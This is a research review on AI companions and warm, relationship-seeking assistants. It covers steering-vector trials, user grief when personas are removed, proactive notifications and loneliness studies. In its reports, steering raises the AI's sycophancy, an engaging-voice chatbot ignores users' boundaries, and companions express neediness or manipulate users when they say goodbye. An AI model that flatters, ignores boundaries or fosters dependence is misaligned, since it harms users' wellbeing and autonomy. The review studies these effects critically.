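Trials by Kirk and colleagues with 3,532 British adults go further, because they varied relationship-seeking behaviour by degrees and followed people for a month. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it transforms in successive layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to this activity at one layer:

*new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector*

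The number λ sets the strength of the steering. A positive λ pushes the model towards a behaviour, a negative λ pushes it away, and zero leaves the model unchanged. To find the vector, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

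The strength of the steering vector, λ, can be set like a dose in a drug trial. An instruction to be "somewhat warmer" doesn't specify an amount, and a user can talk the model out of it, whereas the vector acts on every reply. When simulated users asked for a different manner, steered models moved by less than 0.25 points. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, with little loss of coherence.

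Varying the dose of a behaviour matters because a larger dose may not have a larger effect. In an invented example where an outcome changes by 8λ − 2λ² − 8λ³ points at dose λ, the outcome rises by 2.5 points at λ = 0.5 but falls by 2 points at λ = 1.

| Strength (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outcome | −2 | −3.5 | 0 | +2.5 | −2 |

A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would find no difference, while one that compared the two moderate versions would find a difference of six points. Kirk and colleagues tested all five strengths and fitted curves of this kind. People liked the assistant most, and became most attached to it, at λ = 0.5. They liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it.

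Commercial models may be approaching that peak. An automated judge scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model scored the same as the steered model did at about λ = 0.27.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more often. To separate the effects of warmth and agreement, an evaluator would need a warm version that disagrees with users as often as the cold one does.

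### Liking and wanting over a month

In the main trial, researchers asked 2,026 people to talk to a steered version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to an assistant with or without memory of earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later. The table compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones in the month-long trial.

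| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How likeable the assistant was | +7.4 points |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Reliance on the assistant | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
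| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking (the pleasure an experience gives) and wanting (the urge to seek or continue it). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting may increase while liking decreases.

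After the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points, as people grew less enthusiastic about the relationship-seeking versions and gradually came to like the others more. A company that compares replies after one conversation, as in the training methods described earlier, would therefore overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking assistant a month later.

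Sadness at the end of each week, the main measure of wanting, rose over the month in every condition, and more steeply at higher λ. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose both the assistant and a paid routine that 93% said they had enjoyed. Losing the routine could explain why sadness rose even among people with the coldest versions, but not why it rose more steeply at higher λ, since everyone lost the same routine.

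The researchers also looked for attachment in behaviour. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

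For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They estimate one for every 11 when comparing relationship-seeking versions on emotional topics with relationship-avoiding ones on politics. "Dependency formation" is too strong a label for this measure, which depends only on the direction of each trend. A person whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while sadness rose from 5 to 8 would count. The trial's schedule also fixed how much people talked to the assistant, so unlike the smartphone experiments described earlier, the trial could not show whether anyone would have used it more than they meant to.

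### Wellbeing, memory and beliefs about consciousness

The wellbeing results are null, but the uncertainty interval for the effect on emotional health, −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, excludes an average effect as large as the 0.06 that people gained from six weeks off Facebook. Relationship-seeking versions improved mood by 2.5 points just after a conversation, but this gain also shrank over the month. We can infer little from either result about the heaviest users of companion products, who may talk for hours each night.

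People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial. The comparison with the one-session group was not randomised, and the political discussions may have done people some good.

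The trial is also a rare test of an assistant's memory with human participants. They rated the assistant's recall at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory made the assistant seem slightly more like a friend, but it had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on how much people liked the assistant. The researchers did not ask whether people had become more certain of old grievances, which is the harm an evaluator would expect given the experiments on stored notes.

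Beliefs about AI changed more than wellbeing did. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings, though most still thought they are not. A single session had no significant effect on the second rating a month later. Such a change needn't harm anyone, but it could matter to someone deciding whether it would be cruel to delete an app.

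### Companions that seem to need the user

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose paths from causes, such as training for engagement, through a companion's traits to harms, such as reduced autonomy or poorer relationships with other people. They analyse four traits in detail: a relationship with no natural end, vulnerability to the company withdrawing the product, anxious attachment, and a tendency to make users feel protective of it. They offer these links as hypotheses for others to test.

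Users' accounts make some of these hypotheses plausible. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. Others have described feeling guilty about leaving an account idle, and this guilt may be worse when the companion says it is hurt. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses research that calls this "role-taking", in which users feel that Replika has needs they must look after.

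The vector in the month-long trial combined humour, claimed feelings, invented experiences and interest in the user, so the trial can't show the effect of the assistant expressing a need by itself. Another trial could give two groups the same warm persona, have it tell only one group that it had missed them, and compare how often people in each group opened the app when they would rather have been doing something else. Unlike the manipulative replies to a goodbye described earlier, a remark about having missed someone comes at the start of a chat, where it looks like ordinary politeness.

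### When a persona changes overnight

When a company changes a persona for everyone on a single day, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare people before and after it. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users, about half of whom had a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that had flirted now replied, "let's change the subject". In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

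De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts about Replika from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 to 63 of 9,721. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing it altogether.

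The dates make it very likely that the update caused the outcry. It is much less clear how many users the update distressed. Total posts quadrupled, so the people posting in February were probably a different mix from those posting in January, and users who were indifferent or left without posting do not appear in the data. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't establish causation. They followed it with an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change.

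GPT-4o had no official role as a companion, but users grieved in a similar way when it was removed. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In about 13% of the posts, users described depending on the model for work.

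For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research into disrupted attachment to interpret the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The reasons people gave only partly fit that reading, and someone can miss a companion and also be right that the new model writes worse dialogue. Both collections cover only people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

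These episodes also show that users associate the persona with several parts of the product. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied discussions on the Chinese platform RedNote after several companies restricted or withdrew companions while new national rules were taking effect. Some users saved their chat records and rebuilt the companion elsewhere, but this did not necessarily restore its familiar manner or shared memories. Users judged whether it was the same companion by how it expressed itself, how it treated them and what it could recall. If a company replaces the model, users may therefore see a different companion, even if the name, portrait and notes stay the same.

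### What grief says about harm

Grief after a change is good evidence that people were attached. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 120 Replika users, who expected to mourn their companion (64 out of 100) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). The researchers recruited through Replika's official channels with the chief executive's help, so the respondents were probably unusually devoted users.

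Grief over losing an AI companion doesn't show that the companion was bad for the user, just as grief over a dog doesn't show that the dog was bad for its owner. Grief is also an imprecise measure of attachment, because it depends on how people explain the loss. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people who thought a change was reversible kept trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final looked back on the relationship and moved towards acceptance. Two equally attached users could therefore react differently to the same update.

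A sudden change to a companion can itself harm users, and evaluators should distinguish this from any harm done by the bond. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's situation with two alternatives: having no companion and having a more responsibly designed one. Replika's users were plausibly worse off than they would have been with advance notice, whether or not the companion had been good for them until then. To find out whether it was good for them, researchers would need measures of wellbeing and contact with friends from before the change and several months after it, including for users who never post online. If users felt worse for a fortnight and then better than before, that would count against the companion, whereas a lasting decline would suggest that they had lost something of value.

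### The case for these bonds

Many users reject the idea that their attachment is a symptom. One user quoted by Lai wrote, "The Human-AI connection is not a bug," and another credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Such testimony is direct evidence of what people value, though it can't establish that a product improved anyone's health. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that these relationships deserve moral weight. It points out that users describe Replika as a comfort in distress and an encouragement to explore and grow, which attachment theory treats as core functions of human bonds. Some users had told Replika secrets they had not told any human.

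OpenAI views the same attachment differently. Wu notes that it presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", relative to GPT-4o, as one of GPT-5's improvements. That argument depends on the reliance being unhealthy, and the month-long trial fully supports neither side, since a warmer assistant increased attachment without making the average person measurably better or worse off. A person who enjoys a harmless attachment could reasonably object to a company removing it for their own good.

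People who disagree about the bonds can still agree on how to end them. Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Knox and colleagues mention that some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home instead of dying. In the experiment with imagined updates, the option to restore the old companion lowered expected mourning from 51 to 39. That was still far above the 16 among people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed.

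## Notifications and messages the user did not ask for

In the invented example, the assistant sent the woman a notification on Thursday to ask how her meeting had gone. She had not opened the app or set a reminder. A proactive message is one that an assistant sends without being asked, and it can start a conversation that would not otherwise have happened.

### What assistants send in late 2026

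Users choose the subject, and often the time, of the simplest unprompted messages. For example, ChatGPT's scheduled tasks send reminders, repeat a request at set times, or watch a topic and report changes. OpenAI allows between three and 15 active tasks, depending on the subscription, according to *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026). This limit on tasks doesn't directly cap the number of messages.

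The assistant chooses the subjects of a daily briefing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse for some paying customers in September 2025, and Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that it would show five to ten cards a day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the product did research overnight and delivered the cards in the morning. It drew on stored memories, past chats, ratings of earlier cards, news and, if the user agreed, email and calendar. Pulse worked only with memory switched on, and users could turn off either. An output-level check screened every topic for harmful content. OpenAI has since announced Pulse's retirement and directs users to scheduled tasks, which can produce a similar briefing.

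Some newer assistants also decide when to contact the user. OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, work in the background across a user's apps. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes them as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that they were available worldwide on the Plus plan, and promised that they would "find ways to help before you ask", for instance by noticing a higher internet bill. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration for delivery updates, price alerts* that Google is testing a similar feature in its Messages app, where Gemini can text American users price alerts, delivery updates and daily briefings if they have enabled it.

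Companies have a commercial reason to send such messages. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) argues that people often try an assistant once and then can't think what else to ask, so unprompted suggestions keep them using it. Siegler, an investor who uses several of these products, also describes helpful messages, such as a reminder to answer an email by its deadline, and warns that too many messages will make people switch the service off.

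The best-documented rules for follow-ups in a character's voice come from documents Business Insider obtained in 2025 about Meta's AI Studio, where people create their own chatbots. According to The Decoder, a chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend* adds that the chatbot would not try again if the user ignored the message, and quotes a sample: "Hope you're having a harmonious day! Want movie night picks?" Meta said then that it was testing the feature, and it is unclear whether the same rules apply in late 2026. The rules would protect people who ignore the messages better than people who always answer, since each answer could lead to another conversation and another follow-up.

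### Phones with fewer notifications

Most experiments on notifications predate these products and changed all the alerts on a phone at once. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, recruited smartphone owners in India and analysed the 237 who completed most of the surveys. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm), or not at all. Participants could still open any app to look for messages. The table gives differences from usual delivery in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistical significance at the 5% level.

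| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65* | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56* | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Good mood | +0.49* | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Phone unlocks | −0.60* | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56* |
| Sense of missing important notifications | +0.68* | +0.40 | +0.53* |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day reduced stress and inattention, although people worried more about missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise changed almost nothing. Receiving no notifications raised anxiety without improving attention. Fitz and colleagues suggest that part of the anxiety may have come from the app itself, which did not let participants change the settings.

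The benefits of batching are large compared with those of leaving Facebook, but the evidence for them is weaker. Each group had only about 60 people, and the researchers tested more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Nearly a third of those who started did not complete enough surveys to be included, though dropout was similar in the treated and untreated groups.

Other trials of switching notifications off have produced mixed results. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2016), 30 volunteers spent one working day without notifications and another with them. Without notifications, people felt less distracted and more productive but less connected to others, and some were anxious about replying late. The researchers had planned a week-long trial, but many people refused to take part for that long. In a larger, preregistered trial with 205 people,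 switching notifications off for a week had no effect on screen time or on how often people checked their phones. It increased their fear of missing out, though they felt that they checked their phones out of habit less often.

These trials suggest that the timing of notifications can matter as much as their number, so an evaluator could compare an assistant that sends one evening digest with one that sends the same items separately. The effect of silencing the assistant is harder to predict. Many phone notifications come from friends or colleagues who expect an answer, but nobody is waiting for a reply to an assistant's suggestion for movie night. Silencing an assistant might therefore cause less anxiety than silencing those notifications, except perhaps in people who think of the assistant as a friend.

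### How platforms decide to send fewer

A platform can choose recipients by predicting who will tap on a notification. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists predictions of this kind, including how likely a person is to open Facebook after receiving the message. But people who tap often may be people who would have opened the app anyway. To find out, engineers at Instagram randomly dropped half of the daily digest notifications that were due to go out. As Meta (2022) explains, they used the results to estimate, for each user:

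*added activity = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)*

In an invented example, one user has a 95% chance of opening Instagram without the digest and 96% with it, while another user's chance rises from 30% to 38%. The first user may be more likely to tap on the digest, but sending it to the second raises the chance of a visit by eight times as much. Meta reports that choosing recipients by how much the digest raises their chance of opening the app let it send substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement. It gives no figures, and it says the user experience improved but reports no measure of wellbeing.

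In a companion product, the second user might be a newcomer who has forgotten about a useful app, or someone who is trying to use it less and gives in when prompted. The formula gives both the same score, so a company that follows it could send the most messages to people who are trying to cut back.

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, point out that a system rewarded only for the next tap will always send, since an unsent notification can't be opened. They built a model that also accounts for people learning to ignore notifications after several poor ones. In a 33-day experiment at Twitter, they compared different sending rules with the existing one, which sent a notification if its predicted chance of being opened was high enough.

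| Sending rule | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to the usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, with the limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| New model, best version | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| New model, a stricter version | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

The best version sent fewer notifications and still slightly increased the number of daily users, but sending every notification increased it more. The figures imply that people opened the additional notifications only about a sixth as often as the usual ones, yet those opens still raised the number of daily users. A company judged only on daily users would therefore choose to send everything, which interrupts people most.

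### Letting chance decide each message

Instagram's random dropping resembles a design that health researchers call a micro-randomised trial. Instead of assigning each person once to receive messages or not, the researchers let chance decide at every moment when a message could go out. They then compare what the same people do over the next few hours. If *A* is 1 when a message goes out and 0 when it doesn't, and *Y* is the outcome afterwards, the short-term effect is:

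*effect = average Y when A = 1 − average Y when A = 0*

The averages should include only moments when the person could have received a message.

In a hypothetical trial, a companion app has 100 users and can message each of them at five set times a day for 20 days, which makes 10,000 moments. At each moment, the app has a 20% chance of sending "How did today go?" Users open the app within an hour after 500 of the 2,000 moments with a message (25%) and 800 of the 8,000 without one (10%), so the effect is 15 percentage points. If the researchers measure over 24 hours instead, users open the app after 62% of moments with a message and 60% of those without one. The effect is then only two points, because most of the people who responded would have opened the app later that day anyway.

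The simple subtraction works only if the chance of sending a message is the same at every moment. Suppose half the moments are in the morning, with a 10% chance of a message, and half are in the evening, with a 40% chance. Suppose also that messages have no effect, and that people open the app 5% of the time in the morning and 25% in the evening. The average rate of opening the app is then 21% with a message and 13% without. The subtraction shows a false effect of eight points because more messages go out when people are already more likely to open the app. To correct for this, researchers weight each moment by one divided by the probability of what happened at that moment, whether a message was sent or not. Both averages then come to 15%.

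Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, used this design with 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months. Four times a day, each person had a one in four chance of receiving a message that encouraged either exercise or food with less salt. Across 187,517 of these moments, exercise messages did not detectably change the number of steps people took in the next hour, and an increase of more than about 4% is unlikely. Diet messages did not increase the number of lower-salt choices people recorded in the next day, but people were almost twice as likely to use the app in the hour after one. This result is exploratory because the researchers decided only after the trial to examine app use. The effect shrank over the months but did not disappear.

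The messages may still have helped more slowly. In the wider trial, people given the app and messages took 489 more steps a day after six months, and ate less salt, than people given only a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor. Their blood pressure did not fall more than the other group's. Golbus and colleagues can't tell whether the messages contributed, because everyone with the app also received them.

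Subtracting use at moments without a message from use at moments with one removes any effect common to both, which is a general weakness of the method for studying interaction harm. For example, after a month of messages from an AI companion, someone may start checking the app every hour in case there is a new one. This habit raises use at both kinds of moments, so the method misses it. To detect it, researchers also need to assign some people to receive no proactive messages for the whole period, as a company could do with a holdback group.

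### Why more returns do not show a benefit

When OpenAI explained Pulse's retirement, it said strong engagement with scheduled tasks showed that people value a dedicated place for them. That may be true, but the diet messages doubled app use without detectably changing what people chose to eat. Twitter counted anyone who opened a notification as an active user that day, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the notification may have had no value to that person. A well-timed notification can also lead people to open the app on impulse, whereas the model by Kleinberg and colleagues treats opening it as a considered decision.

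Evaluators therefore need to measure outcomes more than an hour after a message arrives. To study sleep, researchers could randomise whether messages may arrive after 9pm, then compare when people last use their phones and how they say they slept. To measure regret, they could ask people the next day whether they are glad a particular conversation happened. They should also ask about conversations that people started themselves, because some regret is normal with any app. A bill reminder can be tested more directly, by checking whether the person paid on time.

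Opt-out rates, which platforms already record, are a weak measure of annoyance. When Twitter sent 25% more notifications, the share of users who could still receive them did not change significantly, partly because people rarely turn notifications on or off. The measure also doesn't distinguish people who have stopped reading the messages from people who welcome them. An evaluator could instead switch the messages off for everyone after a month and record who turns them back on.

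*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than session length. Proactive messages complicate the count of visits because they directly increase it. Researchers should separately count visits that did not follow a message and check whether these become more frequent over several weeks. They should also use a questionnaire on emotional dependence, since someone may visit often only because the assistant manages their calendar.

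### Messages from companions

There is very little direct evidence on proactive messages from AI companions. A limited search for 2026 studies found no trial that isolates their effect. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on goodbyes come closest, but they tested replies to people already in a conversation. A notification reaches someone who may be working, asleep or with friends, so it could be easier to ignore, or it could do more harm.

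In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant suggested that an emotionally invested companion might be afraid of being ignored, and gave as an example that their own companion sometimes wrote first. Like the Replika users described earlier, participants felt responsible for their companion's wellbeing, so leaving such a message unanswered could feel unkind. A price alert is unlikely to have that effect, so results from ordinary phone notifications may underestimate how strongly users feel drawn to respond to a companion's message.

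A trial could separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of putting it in the character's voice. It would randomly assign new users of a companion app to receive no proactive messages, a plain notice that they can continue their last conversation, or a message from the character sent at the same time of day as the notice. If the character's messages brought people back more often than the notices but also led to more regret and dependence, the company could send only the plain notices. If users preferred the character's messages and were no worse off after two months, there would be little reason to object to them.

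## What studies of companion users found

Researchers have tested whole companion products more often than single features such as notifications. Some studies randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or do another activity for a few weeks, while others surveyed people who already used a companion chatbot. The results seem to conflict, largely because the studies compared the chatbot with different things and many let users decide how much to talk to it.

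### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 statements such as "I lack companionship" and "No one really knows me well". People rate how often each statement describes them, and researchers add up the ratings. The scale measures how isolated people feel, which can differ from how much time they spend with others, so some researchers also ask about that.

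*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an eight-statement version along with separate scales for emotional dependence and problematic use. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. Someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes every night, and would be distraught to lose it, could score high on dependence and low on problematic use. Someone who tries out new characters until 3am without caring about any of them could have the opposite scores.

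Problematic use doesn't always come with loneliness either. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active companion users, grouped them by their answers. Problematic use was highest in two groups, named "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users".

Other researchers borrow their questions from addiction research. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users for *How AI Companionship Develops*, asking about salience (the activity dominates a person's thinking), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping feels unpleasant). These questions are better suited to people who already have a companion than to newcomers. After a week of use, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged only 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence.

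### A companion compared with another activity

People tend to feel less lonely just after talking to a companion. De Freitas and three co-authors tested this in several studies for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief also appeared in a week-long study. The review attributes it to users "feeling heard". A 2024 preprint of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* had predicted that this would matter more than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation, such as by answering promptly and keeping track of what the user had said.

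Trials lasting several weeks have mostly found smaller effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task on more than six days a week, according to time-stamped screenshots. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

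The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, but not after three weeks. The chatbot may have made people want more human contact or left them needier, and the two can't be told apart from the questions asked.

In the Replika group, participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like also tended to believe it had larger effects on their relationships, mostly for the better. Their scores for social health did not correlate with how human-like they found it.

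In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had continued chatting with it, while 62% of those from the word-game group had continued playing. Replika was evidently less habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought out a companion. The null results are less informative because, with about 78 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than seven times the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks.

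*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia's psychology department, describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university recruited 296 students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, each student chatted with a supportive AI "friend", texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer were less lonely on the UCLA scale afterwards. The chatbot did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after using it.

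The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. There are other possible explanations. According to the review, students in the peer group had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A peer at the same university can also become a friend, a benefit of the pairing that has little to do with texting. The researchers caution that the trial did not show chatbots to be harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might gain more than students do.

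Two other studies had more positive results. In one that the review summarises, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students who did not receive the app. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial in which 89 people used a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day and 60 people used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, though not dependent on it, and said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. Neither comparison group had a similar daily activity, so part of any benefit could come from taking time for oneself or from expecting the app to help.

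### Relief within the hour and no change after weeks

These findings are compatible because a mood question after a chat and the UCLA scale measure different things. Suppose a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by ten points on a 100-point scale for an hour, and then the effect disappears. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the improvement is about 0.6 points. The person would truthfully report relief after every session and, two weeks later, say they felt lonely about as often as before.

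Li similarly told 404 Media, a technology news site, that people do report feeling better when researchers ask them right after the interaction. In the same article, Dunigan Folk, one of Li's co-authors, compared chatbots to "social junk food" that may be pleasant in the moment but not nourish people the way human relationships do. That comparison goes further than the trial's results, since the chatbot group ended up no lonelier than the journal group.

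Someone who feels desperate at 2am may value brief relief even if it doesn't solve the underlying problem. The relief becomes a problem if it makes people less motivated to call a friend. To test for this, researchers could message participants at random times for some weeks, asking how lonely they feel and whom they have just been talking to. A single questionnaire at the end might show no change if people felt better after chats but worse at other times.

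### One version of a chatbot compared with another

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people got personal prompts, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got non-personal prompts, such as how history had shaped technology, or could talk about anything they liked. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can compare versions but can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

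Automated classifiers found empathetic responses in 47% of the chatbot's text messages, 43% of its messages in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. The chatbot ignored users' boundaries, such as signs that they were uncomfortable or needed space, in 14% of its messages in the engaging voice and 3% of its text messages. Yet in the later analysis, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. A difference that classifiers detect in the replies therefore does not necessarily lead to a detectable difference in users after a month.

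The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave a different impression. It reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, and that these advantages diminished with heavier use. Personal conversations seemed to leave people slightly lonelier but less dependent. It also reported that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The news site Engadget, in *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*, summarised this as "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness". (OpenAI had released the trial together with an analysis of conversations on its platform.)

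In the later analysis, heavier users still fared worse. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant a version, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes.

### Why heavier use cannot be read as a cause

A chatbot that affects nobody could produce the pattern in the first version of the paper. In an invented example, everyone starts the month with a loneliness score of 2.2. One person in five then has a bad month, perhaps because a relationship ends, and finishes it at 2.7. People having a bad month talk to the chatbot more, and voice makes everyone talk for longer than text does.

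| | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice | Loneliness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad month (one in five) | 8 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary month (four in five) | 4 | 8 | 2.2 |

Among text users, those who talk for eight minutes end up 0.5 points lonelier than those who talk for four. A regression would attribute 0.125 points of loneliness to each extra minute, although the break-ups caused the whole difference. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would not correct this, because everyone started equally lonely.

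Holding daily use time constant when comparing the versions creates a second error. At eight minutes a day, all the text users are having a bad month and all the voice users are having an ordinary one, so voice seems to reduce loneliness by 0.5 points. The researchers can avoid both errors by comparing everyone assigned to text with everyone assigned to voice. Each group averages 2.3, which correctly shows no effect.

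The results from March 2025 could contain this second error because the analysis held daily use constant. Participants assigned to the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of people at any given length of use.

None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. Researchers could test it by randomly varying the amount of use, for instance by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty. They could also assign a version that happens to lengthen conversations, and calculate:

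*effect per extra minute = difference in loneliness between the assigned groups ÷ difference in minutes between the assigned groups*

This works only if the version affects loneliness solely by changing how much time people spend. A voice also changes how the conversation feels, so the trial by Fang and colleagues doesn't meet this condition. The difference in time spent was under two minutes a day, which is small compared with the hours that some companion users spend, and nobody in the trial averaged more than 28 minutes.

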